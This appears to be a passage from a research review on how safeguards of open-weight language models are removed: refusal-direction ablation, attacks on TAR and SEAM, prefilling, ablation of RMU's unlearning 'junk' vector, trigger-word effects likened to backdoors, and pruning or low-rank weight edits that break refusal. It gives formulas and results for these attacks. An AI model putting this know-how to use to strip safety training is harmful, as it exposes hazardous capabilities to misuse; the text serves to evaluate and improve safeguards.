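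Ablating the direction had little effect on general ability. In the largest model of each family, MMLU scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.1 points, and scores on a set of school mathematics problems by between −0.7 and +1.5. Only TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Its questions cover misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse. These results suggest that the direction affects little besides refusal, which one could not have concluded from the algebra of ablation alone.

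Ablation adds little if any skill, however. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study in which removing a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

Arditi and colleagues also found evidence for the direction in a different kind of attack. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that is added to the end of a harmful request to get a model to answer it. In a small Qwen model, harmful requests produced a strong component along the refusal direction. The component stayed strong when random suffixes of the same length were added, but an adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless requests. The parts of the model that contributed most to this component had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The test covered only one suffix in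 one model, but the random suffixes are a good control, and the attack was not designed to target the direction.

Arditi and colleagues call their paper an existence proof. They think their way of finding the direction is probably not the best one, and they don't claim to know what the direction means. It could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

### Where zero lies

Because zero may not be a normal value for the component that ablation removes, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, propose a correction. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is the component's ordinary value on harmless requests. If m₂ is the average activation on those requests, their edit is

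h′ = h − (h·r)r + (m₂·r)r.

In the earlier example, where harmless requests have an average component of 3 along r and harmful ones 5, this edit sets both to 3, the harmless average, instead of 0.

Marshall and colleagues tested the approach on ten models. The correction mattered most in a version of RWKV, a recurrent network that carries a state forward instead of looking back over earlier tokens. Plain ablation made it produce gibberish, but the corrected edit removed the refusal and produced coherent text. From the activations, they found that plain ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

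An evaluator could easily mistake the first of those results for a safeguard that held, because a model that writes gibberish after ablation gives no harmful answers. RWKV's safeguard was as weak as those in the other models, but the ablation used the wrong zero point.

The correction isn't perfect either. Marshall and colleagues got the most reliable control by pushing the component slightly past the two averages. They think this could mean that the direction is a little off or that the edit doesn't erase everything. A more sophisticated erasure method did not improve the results and often made them worse.

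### Several directions, or one

Later researchers have disputed whether a single direction fully accounts for refusal. According to Young's review, Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for refusal directions and found cones of them. A cone is the set of vectors formed by adding positive multiples of a few basic ones. They also found that ablating one direction can change what another does, even when the two are at right angles. Piras and colleagues reported that ablating several directions removes refusal better than ablating one.

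Other results in the same review support the simpler account. Joad and colleagues found that clearly distinct directions produced almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Another group found that one dominant direction governed refusal in Llama-3-8B, while smaller ones, such as a direction for role-play, modulated it.

These findings are compatible because the number of directions involved in refusal doesn't determine how many an attacker must remove. Removing one is enough if the model refuses only when all of them are present, but the attacker must remove every one if each can cause refusal alone. A developer who finds a five-dimensional cone therefore can't conclude that the safeguard is harder to remove than one that depends on a single direction.

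When Petrov, whom Young also cites, matched the harmless requests to the harmful ones by topic, the original method's difference in means gave no working refusal direction. Some of what the usual contrast picks up may therefore be subject matter. The causal tests still hold, because ablating the usual direction does stop refusal, but the direction is harder to interpret. A failed search may also reflect the choice of requests rather than the absence of a direction.

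There is also evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, cited by Young and by Kuo and colleagues, makes this claim in its title. Separate representations would explain an apparent conflict between two earlier findings. One group found that adversarial suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness, whereas Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Both can be true if the suffix blocks refusal but leaves the recognition of harm in place. For a developer, this means that a clear internal signal of harm is poor evidence that refusal will survive tampering.

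There is much less evidence on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Young cites a developer's unreviewed report that an edit found by optimisation did better than direction ablation on gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. This is not enough to show whether one direction still controls refusal when the model reasons first.

### Ablation against TAR and SEAM

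TAR and SEAM both train a model against fine-tuning attacks, but Kuo and colleagues point out that this training doesn't constrain how the model behaves after ablation. An attacker who computes no gradients doesn't trigger SEAM's trap and faces a model with ordinary learned refusals. By this reasoning, SEAM should break about as easily as an unprotected chat model.

The researchers trained both safeguards themselves, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and using the same dialogue data. Their version of TAR teaches the model to prefer refusals, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues built their biosecurity model to lose hazardous knowledge, so the results don't apply to that model. They also varied the length of TAR's simulated attacks to balance harmful compliance against needless refusals, so another team's TAR might be stronger or weaker.

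On BeaverTails, a collection of harmful requests, ablation raised attack success from 13% to 85% for the unprotected starting model, from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR. SEAM broke about as easily as the starting model, as the argument above suggests it would, but that argument gives no reason to expect TAR to resist ablation so much better.

For all these figures, Kuo and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 96 edited models gave a harmful answer. They made these models by editing each of the original model's 32 layers separately at three strengths. An attacker could try all 96 on one important request, but would then have to recognise which reply was correct, and someone who needs the model's help may not be able to.

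Their paper also gives two sets of results for a single edit, one with an edit chosen at random and the other with the edit that worked best on validation requests.

| Requests | Safeguard | No edit | One random edit | One pre-selected edit | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 4% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 4% | 84% | 96% |
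| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 5% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 30% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

For SEAM on BeaverTails, one pre-selected edit achieves most of the attack's success, so breaking the safeguard doesn't require an extensive search. The model also remains usable after the edit. Its MMLU score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, well within the 10% relative loss that Hossain and colleagues allow. On HarmBench the pre-selected edit barely worked, but trying the five top-ranked edits reached 90% success, so the ranking on the validation requests had only put the wrong edit first.

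For TAR on BeaverTails, however, the best single edit raised attack success by one point, and trying 95 more added the other 20. With that many attempts, some could succeed by chance. If each edit had an independent 0.3% chance of turning a refusal into a reply that the judge calls harmful, 96 edits would break about 25% of refused requests. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Kuo and colleagues don't report running the same 96 edits with random directions, and without that control the 26% is weak evidence that TAR's refusal depends on the direction they removed.

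Some TAR cells have two figures because the paper's results are inconsistent. Its main results give 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench, but its comparison of search budgets gives 68% and 77% for what is supposed to be the same full search. The 33% cannot come from that search, because in that comparison five random edits already reach 52% on HarmBench, and further attempts can only raise a best-of-N score. A score of 33% would suggest that ablation barely affects TAR on HarmBench, whereas 77% would put TAR not far behind SEAM. The abstract's statement that safeguarded models start below 10% also conflicts with TAR's 29% on HarmBench before any attack.

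The BeaverTails figure is the same in both places, but another experiment in the paper casts doubt on it. Kuo and colleagues compared five safeguards using a different judge and a held-out part of BeaverTails. Ablation succeeded on 99% of requests for the starting model, 98% for SEAM and about 83% for TAR. TAR still resisted ablation better than SEAM, but by about 15 points instead of 47. Kuo and colleagues do not explain why the gap was smaller.

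The choice of judge may explain some of the difference. Young cites a comparison of automatic judges with human labels, scored by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Keyword matching scored 0.37, a widely used classifier 0.61, and fine-tuned language-model judges about 0.81. Such differences in reliability can easily change an attack success rate, though a change from 26% to 83% would be very large.

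TAR also does not keep its lead in other model families. In tests on models of one to two billion parameters, ablation reached 80% against SEAM and 76% against TAR on Gemma. On Qwen the order reversed, with 16% against SEAM and 26% against TAR. The gap that needs explaining seems specific to TAR on Llama under one judge.

Kuo and colleagues tested a second attack that needs no training, called prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. Prefilling added only about four points to attack success for either safeguard on the 8B models, but it was more effective on smaller models. For SEAM on a 3B Llama, prefilling alone raised attack success from 3% to 20%, ablation alone raised it to 41%, and the two together raised it to 80%. On Qwen, prefilling raised attack success against SEAM from 1% to 34%, twice the rate under ablation. Testing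 only ablation on Qwen would therefore have made SEAM look fairly robust.

### Whether TAR's internals could have forecast the gap

In an appendix, Kuo and colleagues try to explain TAR's better results by examining activations. They ablated the starting model, SEAM and TAR, had each generate 128 tokens, and plotted the final token's activation in two dimensions for harmful and harmless requests. The two groups were furthest apart in TAR, closer in SEAM and closest in the starting model. TAR also resisted ablation best, followed by SEAM and then the starting model, and they suggest that a good safeguard keeps harmful requests clearly distinguishable from harmless ones.

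This explanation is plausible, but it has a serious problem as a forecast because it relies on activations measured after the attack. By the 128th token, the model has already written either a refusal to a harmful request or an answer to a harmless one, and its activations would differ for that reason alone. TAR refused more often, so more of its harmful requests should lie far from the harmless ones, whatever caused the refusals. The plot may therefore show the attack success rate in another form.

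Measuring separation before the attack would be a fairer test, but there is reason to doubt that it would work. Kuo and colleagues plotted the 1B starting model's activations before it generated anything, with the direction already ablated. Harmful and harmless requests were clearly distinguishable, yet ablation broke this model on 68% of BeaverTails requests. After generation, several harmful requests had moved in among the harmless ones, but the model still refused them. Neither result fits well with the idea that separation determines refusal. A wide gap between the two averages might even make a model more vulnerable, since it makes the direction easier to estimate and so perhaps easier to remove.

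It is also unclear which model the appendix describes. It refers to last-layer activations at layer 15. Counting from zero, layer 15 is the last layer of the 16-layer 1B Llama, but the large gap appeared on the 8B model, where layer 15 is only about halfway through. The gap on the 1B model was smaller, 38% for SEAM against 16% for TAR.

Even if the measurement were sound, ranking three models correctly would be weak evidence, since a random guess succeeds one time in six. MMLU accuracy before any attack also ranks the models in order of resistance, with the 8B starting model at 68.0%, SEAM at 63.0% and TAR at 47.4%. TAR had lost about 20 points of general accuracy, which may partly explain why it gave fewer harmful answers. Anyone proposing an internal sign of robustness would need to show that it predicts more than a drop in MMLU accuracy does.

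At least two other explanations are possible, and both concern the attack. The first is that ablation sets the component to zero, which may be an abnormal value for TAR, as it was for RWKV. Consistent with this, a pre-selected ablation made TAR's replies to harmless instructions worse, lowering their word overlap with reference answers from 28.9 to 21.6, but improved the replies of the starting model and SEAM. The damage to TAR was not general, since its MMLU score rose by a point. Repeating the test with the corrected edit of Marshall and colleagues would show whether TAR resisted ablation or whether ablation made its writing worse.

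The second is that Kuo and colleagues edited one layer at a time. Full ablation changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream, 65 in this model, whereas each of their edits changed two. The other layers could still write the refusal component, and Young cites evidence that later layers sometimes compensate for a disabled layer. TAR trains the model against simulated attacks that alter its weights, so the model might well have learned to produce refusal in several places. TAR would then survive one-layer edits but might still fail under the full ablation method from 2024.

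This last idea could be used to make a forecast. Before attacking, a researcher could remove the component at one layer and measure how much of it later layers restore. If TAR on Llama restored most of it and SEAM did not, the researcher could predict the gap between them, and predict that TAR would lose its lead on Gemma, where the restoration should be weak. The measurement requires no harmful output, but nobody has reported making it on these models, so researchers have not yet used TAR's internals to forecast anything.

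The general finding was more useful for prediction. An evaluator who had read the 2024 work and SEAM's objective could have correctly named the intervention and predicted that it would largely succeed on Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of ability. However, Kuo and colleagues did not publish such a prediction in advance, and SEAM's low figure on Qwen would have contradicted a similar prediction for that model.

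### Training-free attacks on other safeguards

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* extends the test to safety pretraining, in which developers filter and rewrite the original training text so that the model learns safe behaviour from the start, instead of adding refusals at the end. The study covers Qwen3.5-9B, a 1B Llama with a self-destructive safeguard, and SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, which was safety-pretrained. It attacked each model through its internal representations, by ablating refusal, and through its text, by combining a malicious system prompt with prefilling. Harmful responses increased substantially, and the study recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights before release.

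The result for SafeLM is the most informative of the three. If refusal training only adds a thin layer over a model's existing behaviour, safety that begins in pretraining might spread through the network and leave no single direction to remove. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) investigates this idea with 1.7-billion-parameter models that differ in how their developers selected and supplemented the training data for safety. It compares each model with an ablated copy on 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. Young reports that the full recipe withstood ablation best. Safety pretraining therefore seems to make refusal harder to ablate than partial versions of the recipe do, but not hard enough to rely on. Newer releases don't consistently resist direction removal better than their predecessors. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that which one resisted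 better depended on the pair and the method.

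## Unlearning that floods the model with large activations

Ablating a refusal direction exposes knowledge that the model had all along. Unlearning is supposed to remove that knowledge, and researchers have tested this claim in most detail on RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU was introduced in 2024 with the WMDP benchmark, and *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) still describes it as one of the most widely used unlearning methods. It is the clearest case so far in which researchers examined a safeguarded model's internals, inferred what the safeguard was doing, and used that inference to undo the safeguard.

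### What RMU trains a model to do

RMU uses a forget set of text on the hazardous subject and a retain set of ordinary text. Before training, the developer draws a random unit vector u, picks a number c, and keeps both fixed from then on. Training minimises

‖h_f − c·u‖² + α · ‖h_r − h_r⁰‖²,

averaged over tokens. Here h_f and h_r are the model's activations on forget and retain text at one chosen layer, and h_r⁰ is the original model's activation on the same retain text. The first term pulls every activation on hazardous text towards a single arbitrary point. The second keeps activations on ordinary text where they were, and α sets the balance between them.

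Shkabrii and colleagues split the first term in two. If m is the mean activation on hazardous text, then

average of ‖h_f − c·u‖² = ‖m − c·u‖² + average of ‖h_f − m‖².

The first part shrinks when all the activations move together towards the target, and the second shrinks only when they collapse onto one another. An attacker may be able to reverse a common shift because it preserves the differences between activations. If the activations collapsed completely, later layers would receive the same input for every hazardous question, and no edit to those layers could recover the answers.

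A small example suggests that training may mostly shift all the activations by the same amount. Suppose two questions produce the activations (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and the target is (0, 10). The average squared distance to the target is 109. Adding 10 to the second coordinate of both gives (3, 10) and (−3, 10) and lowers the distance to 9. Training can therefore remove 92% of this loss without changing the coordinate that distinguishes the two questions, and setting the second coordinate back to zero recovers the original activations. The larger c is compared with ordinary activations, the more of the loss a common shift can remove. This is a good reason to try ablation, though it doesn't prove that training stops at the shift.

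### From a jump in length to an attack

Arditi and Chughtai tried it in July 2024, in a study that took a few days. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) later compared their result with that of a stronger attack. Both studies used the same version of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, which RMU's developers had released after training it to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge.

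This model wrote gibberish in response to hazardous prompts. Arditi and Chughtai ran such prompts through it and the original Zephyr and compared the activations at the last token. The two models diverged sharply at the start of layer 8, where the norm (the length) of the safeguarded model's activations also jumped. The start of layer 8 is the output of layer 7, where the developers had applied RMU's loss. Arditi and Chughtai inferred that the safeguarded model adds a large fixed vector, which they called "junk", to the residual stream when it processes hazardous content, and that RMU otherwise changes almost nothing.

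Based on that inference, they estimated the junk direction as the difference between the two models' mean activations on the same hazardous prompts, once for biology and once for cybersecurity, and ablated both directions. The activations returned to roughly their original lengths, and the model wrote coherent text again. It recovered about 71% of its lost WMDP-Bio score and about 45% of its lost WMDP-Cyber score.

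This is close to a real prediction, because the observation came first and identified both the direction and the kind of edit. Arditi and Chughtai also explained what each outcome would mean: a large recovery would show that RMU hides knowledge, and a small one that it removes knowledge more deeply. But they did not predict how large the recovery would be. It is also unclear how much the internal analysis added, because RMU's loss explicitly includes a fixed vector, and a careful reader of the formula could have proposed the same ablation without examining the model's internals. The activations did confirm that training had produced the shift, and they provided a way to estimate its direction.

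### One direction per layer

Łucki and colleagues used a separate direction at each layer. To find these directions, they had a language model write questions from biology papers, ran the original and safeguarded models on them, and took the difference between the two models' mean outputs at each layer. They then removed each direction at its own layer during the test. This raised WMDP-Bio accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model, while MMLU stayed at about 57%. Removing a single direction across all layers gave 54.2%, which recovered 70% of the lost accuracy and agrees well with the first study. On WMDP-Cyber, removing a separate direction at each layer recovered 93% of the lost accuracy.

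The attack needed only a few of these directions. Ablating the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the three layers RMU had changed, restored the full biology score. Ablating at layer 7 alone brought the score to 56.7%, probably because layers 6 and 7 had already processed some of the noise and added the results to other parts of the stream, which removing the layer 7 direction did not affect.

These results change the interpretation of the first study. Arditi and Chughtai had concluded that RMU works partly at a deeper level, because 29% of the biology loss and 55% of the cybersecurity loss remained after ablation. A neuron in the feed-forward part of a layer has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the stream. RMU's code changes only the output weights, so they suggested that neurons that respond to hazardous content might now add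 junk in place of any useful information they used to add. Ablation would remove the junk without restoring that information, which would explain the remaining loss. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

Ablating three better-chosen directions was enough to recover the missing biology knowledge, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights. Ablation only subtracts from the activations, and the three directions contain about 12,000 numbers in total and are the same for every question, so they cannot supply the answers to a 1,273-question test. For biology, the "deep" part therefore seems to have been mostly a limit of the first attack rather than a property of RMU. Some neurons may still have lost their old role, but if so, the model could pass this test without them.

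Full recovery on multiple-choice questions is good evidence that RMU left the knowledge in place, but weaker evidence that an attacker would get reliable help. Łucki and colleagues scored a model by which answer option it gave the highest probability, so a model can score well even if its written answers are useless. Arditi and Chughtai noticed that their ablated model's written answers were coherent but sometimes differed from the original model's.

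RMU's developers did not claim that it protects against this kind of attacker. According to Łucki and colleagues, the developers assumed that users could not access the weights, and they themselves reported that fine-tuning undoes the method. The problem arises when someone uses RMU to protect an open-weight release.

### Why the same ablation works unevenly

Łucki and colleagues ran the same attack on models with two other safeguards, which they trained themselves from the original Zephyr. The first, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is an unlearning method that lowers the probability of unwanted answers compared with the original model. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), is a form of preference training. They used refusals as the preferred replies to hazardous questions, so DPO served as an example of ordinary refusal training. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio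 and 58.1% on MMLU.

| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio, safeguarded | WMDP-Bio, ablated | Recovered share | MMLU, safeguarded | MMLU, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 64.7% | 101% | 57.1% | 57.3% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 45.1% | 45% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 50.7% | 62% | 49.7% | 46.7% |

The extra 1% for RMU is about four questions, too few to be meaningful. The NPO result is weaker than it looks, because the NPO model's MMLU score fell by 12.5% in relative terms. Hossain and colleagues allow a drop of at most 10%, so this attack on NPO wouldn't count under their rule.

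The losses largely explain the difference. RMU's loss pushes activations at one layer towards one fixed vector, and difference in means is well suited to finding a constant shift. NPO and DPO constrain only the model's outputs, so training can change activations at any layer and change them differently for different questions. If a safeguard moves one question's activation by (0, 5) and another's by (0, −5), the average shift is zero and difference in means finds nothing. The layer tests fit this explanation. Ablating a single layer never took NPO or DPO above about 38%, and the best layer was in the middle of the network.

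The loss of general ability probably has a similar cause. RMU's vector is arbitrary, so the original model probably relied little on that direction, and removing it does little harm. The directions that separate an NPO or DPO model from the original come from training on real answers and may overlap with directions the model uses for other things.

Łucki and colleagues suggest instead that NPO shows signs of deeper unlearning. But in their own experiments, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of unrelated text fully restored the hazardous score under all three safeguards. NPO resists ablation better than RMU, but this seems to reflect how it hides knowledge rather than how much it removes. So if one kind of edit recovers only a small share of the score, that is poor evidence that the model has forgotten.

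### What access to the original model contributed

All of these attacks used the original Zephyr to find the directions. Comparing the two models on the same hazardous text cancels out the subject matter and leaves only what the safeguard changed. But an attacker who has the original model has no reason to attack the safeguarded one, so the 101% is best read as a diagnosis of RMU, not as a measure of the risk of releasing only the safeguarded model.

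Łucki and colleagues also estimated directions from the safeguarded models alone, by comparing activations on hazardous questions with activations on harmless text. For RMU, ablating the directions found by contrast with Wikipedia text raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to 52.5%, and using general exam questions instead raised it to 54.6%, recovering 66% and 72% of the lost accuracy. MMLU fell to 52.4% and 53.7%, presumably because hazardous and harmless text differ in topic as well as in the junk activations, so ablation also removed some ordinary biology knowledge. An attacker without the original model would thus still have recovered about two thirds of the lost accuracy, with a moderate drop in MMLU.

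The other safeguards did not follow this pattern. Attacks recovered more from NPO without the original model than with it (49.4% against 45.7% in the same set of experiments). For DPO, the score was 47.8% with one kind of harmless text and 56.1% with the other. The appendix that reports these figures also gives 56.1% for DPO with the original model, but the main results give 50.7%, so the recovered share for DPO could be 62% or 77%. Differences of five or ten points between safeguards shouldn't carry much weight when the choice of comparison text, or an unexplained change between two runs, can change the score by as much.

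The format of the question can matter even more. In a further test on RMU, Łucki and colleagues ablated the direction along which activations varied most instead of the difference in means. Accuracy reached 53.7% when they put the questions in the model's chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns, but only 34.1% without the markers. An evaluator who tried only the questions without markers would have concluded that this direction hardly mattered.

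### Forget-set words as triggers

RMU's vector appears only on hazardous text, so something has to switch it on. Łucki and colleagues looked for the switch by comparing the activations of successive tokens in one hazardous question. Up to the 22nd token they differed from one another. The 23rd was the first piece of a technical word about disease, and from there on the activations at layer 7 were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (The two shifted activations in the earlier example, (3, 10) and (−3, 10), have a cosine of 0.83, so activations can look almost identical by this measure and still hold the information that separates them.)

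Biological words trigger the switch even when the user means no harm. When Łucki and colleagues asked the model how to protect themselves from bacteria, it began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled a word, and soon produced nonsense. They think the problem compounds, because each mildly biological word in the reply adds noise that makes the rest of the reply worse.

*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) develops this observation into a general account. In a backdoor attack, someone poisons a model's training data so that the model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular word. Dang, Hoang and colleagues argue that RMU's forget term has the same structure, with words from the forget set as the triggers and c·u as the response. Training associates the two even though nobody intends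 to create a backdoor. On this view, the model still has the knowledge but has learned to disrupt itself when a trigger appears.

The account predicts that an unlearned model will fail harmless questions that contain a trigger word. To test this, Dang and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one of the wrong answer options with a virus name that is common in the forget set. If anything, this should make the questions easier, since the new option is usually absurd. But compared with the original model, accuracy fell by 19% for RMU and by 30% for a variant that adapts c to the length of each activation.

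A second prediction is that a larger c should do more damage to answers to harmless questions. Dang and colleagues model the effect of a trigger word as random noise added to the activation, and show that the noise in the output grows with the noise added. Accuracy did tend to fall as they raised c, so a developer who raises it to suppress hazardous answers more firmly can expect lower accuracy on ordinary questions.

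These are good tests because they could have proved the account wrong. But the theory behind them fits RMU less well than the results do. It assumes that the noise is small and averages to zero, whereas RMU works by adding a large vector that always points the same way. Other safeguards also show the effect. Six based on preference training, including versions of NPO and DPO, lost an average of 43% of their accuracy on the altered questions, about twice as much as RMU and its variants. Sensitivity to trigger words seems to be a general failing of current unlearning methods, so finding it in a model doesn't show that the model is being flooded.

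On the trigger view, an attacker could also prevent the noise instead of removing it afterwards. Łucki and colleagues first altered the text of WMDP-Bio questions at regular intervals, without regard to the model's internals, and the RMU model's score did not improve. They then used the junk direction to find the tokens that set off the noise and altered only those, which brought the RMU model within 2.2 points of the original model. The first experiment is a good control because it made the same kind of change without the internal analysis. The questions altered in the second experiment also raised the score of an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, by up to 29%, which is some evidence that the mechanism is not specific to one model.

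Prompting does little once the noise has started. Prefilling the opening of a correct answer did not help the model recover. Adversarial suffixes had seemed not to work on RMU for the same reason, because the trigger word has already set off the noise by the time the model reads the suffix. When Łucki and colleagues searched for strings to put before the question, accuracy rose to 53.9%, a recovered share of 70%. They warn that noise-based unlearning can look robust in such tests merely because the noise makes the standard search fail, much as Athalye and colleagues found with image classifiers.

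Dang and colleagues propose a way to recover accuracy on harmless questions that contain trigger words. During training, they add a little random noise to the activations the model must reproduce on retain text, so that it learns to tolerate small disturbances. This recovered about a third of the accuracy that RMU had lost to trigger words, and over 80% for two RMU variants. They acknowledge that the method does not erase the hazardous knowledge. It makes the safeguarded model more useful to ordinary users, but there is no reason to expect it to make the model more resistant to ablation.

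### Comparing norms, and the untested case of clamping

A jump in activation norms led Arditi and Chughtai to the right attack on RMU, so norms might serve as a general warning sign. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) measured them for three safeguards on Zephyr: RMU, RepNoise and their own method, ELM. RepNoise trains activations on harmful text to resemble random noise. ELM trains the model to continue hazardous text as it would if a novice had written it. To measure fluency, they had each model write about the unlearned subject and computed the text's perplexity under a different model. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is, so gibberish scores high.

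| Safeguard | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | Perplexity | Norms on hazardous text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 | Normal |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 | Disturbed through all layers |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 | Disturbed early, normal from the middle layers |
| RepNoise | 29.7% | 37.7% | 53.3% | 25.0 | Little changed |

All three safeguards lower the biology score to about 30%, but their norms differ greatly, so norms don't measure how much a model seems to have forgotten. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that RMU's disturbance in the late layers ruins its fluency. ELM fits that idea, but RepNoise doesn't, because its text is as poor as RMU's even though its norms are nearly normal.

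A persistent jump in activation norms suggests that the safeguard adds a large vector, and so that ablation may work as an attack. The absence of a jump is much weaker evidence against ablation, because a safeguard can rotate an activation from (5, 0) to (3, 4) without changing its norm, and ablating the right direction might still undo the rotation. For ELM, the early disturbance in norms suggests which layers to examine, but norms alone can't show whether one direction accounts for it or whether the knowledge is still in the model.

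*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU's developers credited its effect to the increased length of the activations and not to any particular direction. If so, clamping the norm to its usual value should undo the safeguard. Because of layer normalisation, however, only clamping the component along the junk direction should do much to undo it. Running both kinds of clamp on the same model would show which explanation is right, but none of these studies of RMU reports either one.

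### RMU-style methods in 2026

Recent work has varied the target vector. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues replace the random vector with one that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or refusal. Their forget term is

‖h_f − (h_f⁰ + c·w)‖²,

where h_f⁰ is the original model's activation on the same hazardous text and w is the concept's direction. With the truthfulness direction, Zephyr's WMDP score fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, almost as far as with a random vector, and its accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. With the refusal direction, Llama-3-8B's WMDP score fell from 58.7% to 31.8%, but the model then refused every harmless instruction in the test. The side effects clearly don't stay within the hazardous subject.

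This loss looks less resistant to tampering than RMU's, which penalises differences between activations on hazardous text. The new term reaches zero when every activation equals its original value plus the same offset, c·w. A perfectly trained model would therefore keep all the original content at that layer, and subtracting the offset would restore the original activations exactly. Dang and colleagues concede that their methods may only mask knowledge, and say they aimed to study the side effects rather than achieve true erasure.

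Developers can't easily avoid this problem by varying the vector. In one of their experiments, drawing a new random vector at every training step barely lowered the WMDP score, from 54.4% to 53.1%, whereas a fixed vector lowered it to 26.5%. The cosine similarity between the trained and original activations was 0.98, compared with 0.11 for the fixed vector. The best compromise between many random targets is their average, and random offsets average to about zero, so the model learns to keep its original activations. In this form, the method therefore needs a constant direction, which is what ablation removes.

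*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) replaces u with a vector whose entries are each +1 or −1, then multiplies each entry by a score for how important that feature is to the text. The offset can therefore differ from one hazardous text to another. Whether this hinders an attacker depends on how much the scores vary across those texts. If the scores are similar, the offsets will be nearly parallel and one direction will still capture most of them. A developer could check this before release by measuring how much of the total shift lies along its average direction.

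Xiao and colleagues changed RMU for a different reason, to make relearning slower. They remove the dominant components from each activation before comparing it with c·u. The revised term still drives activations towards one fixed vector, and it does not directly constrain the dominant components, where most of the variation between texts lies. If the direction experiments' account of RMU is right, ablation should undo this version at least as easily as the original.

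Shkabrii and colleagues depart further from the original with PINT, a method that has no target vector. PINT reduces the statistical dependence between the model's final-layer activation and the next token of the text to be forgotten, so that the activation no longer helps to predict that token. They prove that whenever RMU's loss is small, PINT's is small too, since activations that have all collapsed to one point can't predict anything. The converse does not hold, because PINT lets activations differ as long as the differences don't help to predict the next token. An attacker would therefore have no prescribed vector to look for. But PINT's objective applies only at the final layer, so a model could satisfy it by computing the answer in earlier layers and scrambling it in the last few. An evaluator should test those earlier layers before concluding from the missing vector that the knowledge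 is gone.

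## Safeguards stored in few or low-rank weight changes

Ablation removes a safeguard's effect from the activations, but the safeguard itself is a change to the weights. If training made that change in only a few places, a researcher might be able to find and remove them. Researchers have tried this since early 2024, first on models trained to refuse or to avoid toxic language, and later on unlearned models.

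### Cutting out the weights behind refusal

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for the weights behind refusal in two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They estimated how much each weight w matters for a set of texts by averaging

importance of w = |w · ∂L/∂w|

over the texts, where L is the loss. To a first approximation, this is how much the loss would change if w were set to zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1. They scored every weight twice, once on refusals of harmful requests and once on answers to ordinary instructions.

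When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that mattered most for refusal, the 7B model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tests fell from 58% to about 35%. Guessing would score about 38%, since three of the tests have two answer options and three have four. When the researchers spared any weight that also ranked high for ordinary instructions, deleting less than 3% of the weights raised attack success from zero to over 90%, while accuracy stayed above 50%.

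They also worked with ranks. A matrix of rank 4,096 is a sum of 4,096 rank-one pieces, and an attacker can remove some of the pieces and leave the rest. If Πˢ projects onto the outputs most used in refusals and Πᵘ onto those most used in ordinary answers, the part to subtract is

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W,

which is what refusal uses and ordinary answers do not. Removing fewer than 100 ranks per matrix, about 2.5%, was enough to break refusal. One edit of this kind raised attack success to 71% under normal use and left accuracy at 58%.

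The rank result is the more convincing of the two. Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so nonsense would count too, and only the accuracy score guards against that. An accuracy of 50% is a relative loss of 14%, more than the 10% that Hossain and colleagues allow. The sizes also came from a search over many cut-offs, so they describe the best edits found and were not predicted in advance. They are only upper bounds on the edit size needed, since Arditi and colleagues later in 2024 broke refusal in the same model family with a rank-one edit to each matrix.

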